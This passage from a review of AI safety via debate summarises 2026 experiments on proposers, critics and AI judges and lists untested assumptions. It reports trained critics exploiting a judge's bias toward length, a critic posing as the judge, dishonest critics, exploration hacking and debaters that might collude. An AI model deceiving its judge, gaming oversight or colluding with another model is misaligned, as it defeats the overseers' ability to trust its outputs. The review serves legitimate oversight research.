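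The proposer apparently kept improving because a correct solution was still more likely to survive. These results came from single training runs, and the model could already solve most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. Together with the DeepMind runs, where accuracy collapsed if Bob could write as much as he liked, the results suggest that a dishonest critic can be either harmless or ruinous to the proposer, and nobody can yet predict which.

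### Does the opponent have to learn?

The 2018 argument relied on both debaters improving through self-play. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a benefit from this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), with a team that included Pfau and Simon Marshall. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and an AI judge scored the results. They then imitated the effect of training, without training any model, by selecting what the judge scored highest. For example, a "best-of-ten" proposer submits whichever of ten solutions is most likely to win, and a best-of-ten critic uses the most damaging of ten critiques.

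The main experiments used 28 programming, formal proof and puzzle questions with checkable answers. Without a critic, choosing the programming solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. On programming and puzzles, adding a critic helped more than giving the proposer the same amount of extra thinking. On formal proofs, extra thinking helped more, and adding a reply from the proposer made results worse.

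Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy compared with using an ordinary prompted critic. If this holds generally, developers could keep much of debate's benefit without using critics trained to deceive, but the main theoretical reason for making the debaters compete would matter much less in practice.

In preliminary runs at DeepMind, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic, and concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. A difference in method could explain the conflict. Selection can only pick from what a model already produces, while training can take a trick the model almost never used at first, such as posing as the judge, and make the model use it on every question. A fixed critic may cope with selection but not with training. Arcadia Alignment regards the question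 as open, partly because its sample was too small to detect a modest benefit from a better critic.

### A trial of prover-estimator debate

None of these training experiments split claims into subclaims, as recursive debate requires. Guan and Hou, two Harvard researchers, tried this in *When Debate Fails* (2026). They trained small Llama models (one to eight billion parameters) to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY questions. Larger AI models judged the final subclaims.

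The models barely learned. Bob's accuracy in estimating subclaims stayed around 60%, and Alice behaved much as she had before training. In a sample debate, her subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob rated most of them close to 50% even though he could read the passage. Guan and Hou conclude that the rules reward honest play in theory but that ordinary training does not lead to it. They call this mismatch structural, not a result of small scale.

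Their evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. They acknowledge that the models were small, the debates shallow and the judge's verdicts noisy. They also trained Bob to predict the judge's verdicts accurately, whereas in the original game he gains what Alice loses. The system learned almost nothing, so the trial can't show which strategy successful training would favour. It also leaves open whether debaters can learn the winning strategy at all, which Lechner and colleagues consider the central question. It does show that writing sensible subclaims is a separate skill, and that current rules do little to reward it directly.

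### Assumptions that remain almost untested

By early December 2026, there seemed to be no published study in which people judged debaters trained by reinforcement learning to win. Carro and colleagues used human judges but untrained debaters, and the DeepMind team used trained debaters but an AI judge. Khan and colleagues came closest in 2024, when they had people judge debates whose arguments were selected for persuasiveness, but selection is a weaker form of optimization than training. The trained critics exploited an AI judge's bias toward length and emphasis, and people have biases too, so success with untrained debaters is weak evidence that human judges would be reliable with trained ones.

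Developers may not plan to use human judges at all. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI systems to judge the next generation, because one piece of an AI agent's work can run to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. People would write the rules and audit the results. The premise about the judge would then apply to an AI judge and those audits. The judges in the 2026 training experiments were general-purpose models following instructions, and nobody had shown that their verdicts matched careful human verdicts on questions without known answers.

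Stability has received even less attention, and no experiment described here measured it. Guan and Hou could not measure it because their subclaims were unrelated to the main claim, so the debates could not show how errors in one would affect the other. Their debates were also too shallow to test obfuscated arguments. In the mathematics and programming experiments, the judge could read the entire proposed answer. The evidence for obfuscated arguments still comes mainly from OpenAI's debates between people, and no AI experiment has shown that the newer rules defeat them.

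All of this will be harder to measure on less clear-cut tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and replacing known answers with the judgments of a stronger AI that is kept out of training. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but it would miss any error that both judges share.

Experiments also provide little evidence about debaters that already have aims of their own. The DeepMind test of misaligned debaters relied on instructions in a prompt. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, and they left misbehaviour learned in earlier training to future work. Experiments with small models by Brown, Kirch and colleagues suggest that exploration hacking could be a significant problem in debate. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters try as hard as they can to win, so training has to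 begin with models that are not already misaligned enough to collude. No experiment has yet shown how a developer would check this.
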